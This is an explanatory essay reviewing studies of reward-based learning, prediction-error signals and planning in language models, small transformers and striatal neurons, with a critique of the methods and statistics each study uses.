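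People show similar patterns, and perseveration is again a possible explanation. With these learning rates, a machine's estimated value rises from 0.25 to 0.47 dollars after a single payout of 0.50 dollars, and then takes six losses in a row to fall back below 0.25. An agent that tends to repeat its choices could behave in much the same way. Schubert and colleagues did not include perseveration in any of the models they compared, though they acknowledge that another process could explain the result.

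They also trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to earn as much as possible in these games. Fits to the transformers' choices showed the same asymmetries, and Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks. They also say that networks trained in this way come close to Bayes-optimal learning, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Suppose a Bayesian learner considers every payoff probability equally likely at first and has seen n payoffs from a machine. After the next payoff, it moves its estimate by

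(r − estimate) / (n + 3)

The fraction 1/(n + 3) is the same after a win and a loss, but it shrinks as evidence accumulates. A delta rule with fixed learning rates cannot reproduce this shrinkage, so fitting one may give unequal rates for wins and losses to compensate. The fitted asymmetry could therefore come from a learner that treats good and bad news equally. Schubert and colleagues analysed only their transformers' choices, although they could also have looked inside the transformers for separate responses to good and bad news.

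### Prediction errors inside Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) fitted learning models to the choices of Llama 3 70B and then examined its activations. In their main task, Llama chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, chose left or right again and received points. Every choice had a fixed result. Llama played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each run, and often found the best route. A smaller version of Llama did no better than chance.

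Q-learning explained Llama's choices best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A version that ignored later rewards scored 2,864, and a model that only repeated earlier choices scored 5,745. Q-learning has a clear advantage, but its fit is not especially close. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices Llama made itself, guessing would score about 3,188, and Q-learning gave Llama's actual choice a typical probability of only 0.55. Demircan and colleagues suggest that adding a preference for repetition might improve the fit. They did not fit an actor–critic model.

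The researchers then looked for signals inside Llama that matched the Q-learner's prediction errors. Each of Llama's 80 processing blocks represents a token (a word or part of a word) with 8,192 numbers, called activations. One number often helps represent several things, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is easier to interpret than a single number, and a researcher can switch it off and put the altered activations back into the model.

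The researchers also gave Llama two prediction tasks. In one, it read the moves and rewards of a Q-learning program on a five-by-five grid and predicted the program's next move. In the other, it read a sequence of words generated by a random walk through a hidden network and predicted the next word. The word task had no rewards, but prediction errors can also be used to learn which words tend to follow later. The table shows how closely the best features matched the prediction errors and what happened when the researchers switched such features off.

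| Task | Correlation with prediction error | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for points | 0.58 | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Predicting moves on the grid | 0.75 or more, for four features | Worse predictions |
| Predicting words | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent |

The best possible accuracy in the word task was 25 per cent, because each word had four equally likely successors. In the two tasks with rewards, switching off features with the lowest correlations had little or no such effect. Forcing the prediction-error feature to a negative value in the choice task also weakened the match between later activations and the Q-learner's values and errors.

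These interventions are good evidence that Llama uses the features to do the tasks, but the evidence that the features are prediction errors is weaker. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the feature, and the researchers picked this feature because it had the highest correlation. They also set the Q-learner to average its errors over the last four transitions, partly because this matched the activations well. The control features are also weak, because a feature with a very low correlation may have little influence on anything. A better control would be equally active and influential but unrelated to prediction errors.

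The grid results also need a separate interpretation because Llama was predicting what a Q-learning program would do. Tracking the program's values would help with this task even if Llama would learn differently when choosing for itself.

The signals also do not distinguish Q-learning from actor–critic learning, since both use prediction errors. But in actor–critic learning, unlike Q-learning, the error after a payoff from machine A depends on what machine B has paid. An experimenter could therefore write several prompts whose histories differ only in B's payoffs, and check whether the feature's response to a win on A changes.

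*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related signal in language models, where the activity of a small group of "dopamine neurons" tracks a prediction error while a model works through a problem. The researchers estimate the value after each paragraph of an answer by having the model finish the answer several times from that point and taking the share of correct endings. Ignoring discounting, the error for a paragraph is the change in this value, so a rise from 4 correct endings out of 10 to 7 out of 10 gives an error of +0.3. A model could use such a signal to detect that its reasoning is going well without using it to update the value of an action, so the signal is not direct evidence of learning from reward.

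Mathematical work shows how a transformer could learn from prediction errors. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a result showing that, with suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer carries out one step of value learning on the record in its input. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extend this to control. They give exact weights that make one block perform an actor–critic update, and other weights that make it perform SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action actually taken. They also trained transformers to copy these updates, and the trained weights had the predicted structure.

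The type of network therefore doesn't determine which of the two families of rules it follows. The weights must also be interpreted carefully, because different weights can produce the same update. In Liang and Lai's construction, multiplying one weight matrix by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, a change in one parameter of a hybrid model can cancel a change in another.

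### Computing the route in advance

Llama learned mainly from ordinary text, whereas Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained small transformers specifically to navigate and examined how they did so. Each training example contained a record of exploration in a new five-by-five grid or branching maze, followed by a current location, and the network had to give the best next move. In tests with fixed weights, the network performed nearly optimally in a new grid after seeing the reward once. It also took shortcuts through places missing from the record in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices.

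These shortcuts look like planning, and Fang and Rajan could also predict a location's value from the network's activations on the grid. However, the activations matched straight-line distance to the goal better than they matched the value based on the available moves, so the apparent value signal mostly reflected the network's representation of the grid's layout. In the mazes, the activations predicted value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network from most locations.

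To test for planning, the researchers blocked the network's access to parts of the record at the moment of decision. A planner would need the remembered moves between its current location and the goal to work out a route, but the network did not need them. On the grid, its decisions depended mainly on moves near the current location and near the goal. It appeared to place both locations on an internal map, compute the direction from one to the other and move that way.

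The network used a different strategy in the mazes. A test maze had 127 locations, and the best move was back towards the entrance at all but six of them. These six lay on the route from the entrance to the reward. While processing the record, the network appeared to work backwards from the reward and mark the remembered moves that lay on this route. It then looked up the moves recorded for its current location. If one was marked, it followed the route. Otherwise, it moved towards the entrance.

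Fang and Rajan tested this by limiting which parts of the record the last layer could use. Its decisions were unaffected when it could use only the moves recorded for the current location, but they got worse when it could use only unmarked moves. In these networks, the record comes before the current location and its processing cannot be revised afterwards, so the marks must already be in place when the network receives that location.

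Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither standard model-free learning, because it doesn't choose by comparing stored values, nor standard model-based planning, because it doesn't trace a route at the moment of choice. But it works backwards from a reward using knowledge of what leads to what, so one could also call it planning done in advance. The retrospective learner of Doody and colleagues is similarly hard to classify, because it uses its knowledge of the transitions before the next choice. The blocking experiments are good evidence about when the computation happens, which is hard to infer from the choices.

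### Testing for posterior sampling

Fang and Rajan's training method produces a decision-pretrained transformer. In theory, such a transformer becomes a posterior sampler if its network is expressive enough and its training data is unlimited. A posterior sampler keeps a probability distribution over the rewards each action might give, draws one possibility from it and takes the action that would be best if that possibility were true. Thompson sampling is the standard example.

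Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained transformers behave like Thompson samplers on bandit tasks. A Thompson sampler that initially considers all payoff probabilities equally likely for machines A and B chooses B with probability 1/2. This rises to 2/3 after one win on B, or falls to 1/3 after one loss on B. After a win and a loss on B, in either order, it is 1/2 again. Order does affect a delta-rule learner. If it starts at zero with a learning rate of 0.2, it values B at 0.16 after a win and then a loss, but at 0.20 after a loss and then a win.

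The first test checked for this independence from order. For each of 5,000 bandits, the researchers sorted a record of choices and rewards by reward. In tasks with continuous rewards, they also replaced individual rewards while keeping each machine's total the same. Neither change should affect the choice probabilities of a posterior sampler for these tasks. The transformers' probabilities changed systematically in all 56 tests of the basic model.

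The second test compares present choice probabilities with expected future ones. Before its first trial, the Thompson sampler in the example considers a win and a loss on B equally likely. Its probability of choosing B after a trial on B will therefore be 2/3 or 1/3, which averages to 1/2, the same as before the trial. Any posterior sampler must have this property, called the martingale property, when it generates future outcomes from its own predictions. Chen and colleagues built two versions of the transformer that predict rewards as well as actions, to generate such futures. One version failed every test and the other passed only two.

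The transformer that failed all but two of these tests had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling on one type of bandit, so comparing scores would have suggested the wrong rule. The researchers also changed the architecture of two of the models so that the order of the record could not affect them. These models passed the sorting test automatically but still failed when the researchers replaced individual rewards. The one model to which the martingale test applied failed that too.

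With 5,000 samples per test, even a small deviation can be highly significant, so the tests do not show that the transformers are far from posterior sampling. The order test also assumes that the learner's model treats payoffs as constant. A Bayesian learner whose model allowed payoffs to drift should give more weight to recent outcomes. The martingale test does not need this assumption, so it provides stronger evidence against exact posterior sampling. Neither test uses activations, but both need exact choice probabilities for many alternative records, which an experimenter can get from a network but not from an animal.

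### Using a behavioural model to guide the search

Guiomar and colleagues used a fitted behavioural model to decide what to look for inside a language model. In their button game, people lost 1.5 percentage points compared with the best possible strategy by choosing less informative buttons, and 5.8 points by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Language models that reasoned at length lost 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through wrong conclusions. Centaur performed near chance, even though it was trained on human choices.

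The behavioural model includes a memory parameter that determines whether early or recent evidence counts more. For every group of people and language model tested, it predicted new choices better than a simple frequency model did, and its parameters were mostly recoverable from simulated data. The researchers then recorded the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, during 50 games at each of two reasoning settings.

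In one example game, the evidence favoured button C until around round 11 and then favoured A. With more reasoning, the fitted memory followed this change. In round 12, the activations moved away from the pattern typical of choosing C, and from round 14 they settled near the pattern for A. With less reasoning, both the fitted memory and the activations continued to favour C.

This agreement is limited evidence for the fitted memory. The researchers defined the typical patterns by the buttons the model chose, so a model that keeps choosing C will tend to have activations near the pattern for C, whatever process produces that choice. The detailed comparison also covers only one game. Guiomar and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational and suggest changing the activations to test whether they affect the choices.

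### Neurons that only appear to store values

The same problem has affected research on animals for longer. Many studies have reported neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, whose firing tracks the value of a particular action. Such neurons would be evidence for Q-learning over an actor that stores only response weights. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argue that each of these studies has at least one of two flaws.

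A stored value changes gradually because each value is mostly carried over from the previous one, and a neuron's firing can drift for reasons unrelated to the task. Two slowly changing series often rise or fall together by chance. Ordinary significance tests treat every trial as independent evidence, so a chance correlation between the two can appear significant.

A standard approximation shows the size of the problem. Suppose that consecutive values have a correlation of 0.9, as they would with a learning rate of 0.1 and an update on every trial. If a neuron's firing on consecutive trials has a correlation of 0.2, then 200 trials provide only about as much information as

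200 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 139

independent trials. A test meant to give false positives for 5 per cent of unrelated neurons would then give them for about 10 per cent. If the firing has a correlation of 0.5, the false-positive rate is about 23 per cent. A population with no value coding at all could therefore appear to contain many value neurons.

The other flaw is that the experiments and analyses cannot separate action values from other quantities in the decision. For example, a neuron that represents how strongly the animal prefers B to A would fire more as the value of B rises and less as the value of A rises. If an analysis has a 50 per cent chance of detecting each relation, and the chances are independent, it will detect exactly one of them in half of such neurons. Those neurons will look as if they store the value of a single action, although an actor with response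 weights and no action values could produce the same firing.

The dispute continued after 2018. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) defend the view that neurons represent action values. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* describes an experiment in which researchers intervened by stimulating dopamine neurons while mice made choices. They recorded 5,109 units (signals attributed to single neurons) across the striatum, and report that the stimulation was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons.

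This result shows that dopamine activity can cause such signals, which a correlation alone could not show. But the researchers identified the signals using values from a fitted Q-learning model, so it is still difficult to separate values from preferences. To find out whether the signals drive choice, an experimenter would have to change the activity of the striatal neurons themselves and see whether the animal chooses differently.

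A drop in performance after disrupting a signal is limited evidence for a particular learning model, because disrupting any signal that the task requires can make a learner worse. A more specific test would change the signal by a known amount and compare the effect with the model's prediction. If a Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 5, adding 0.5 to its prediction error after it chooses B should raise B's value by 0.1. On the next trial, the log-odds of choosing B should be 0.5 higher than without the change. Researchers could try this in Llama by increasing the prediction-error feature after a single outcome and measuring the probability of the next choice.
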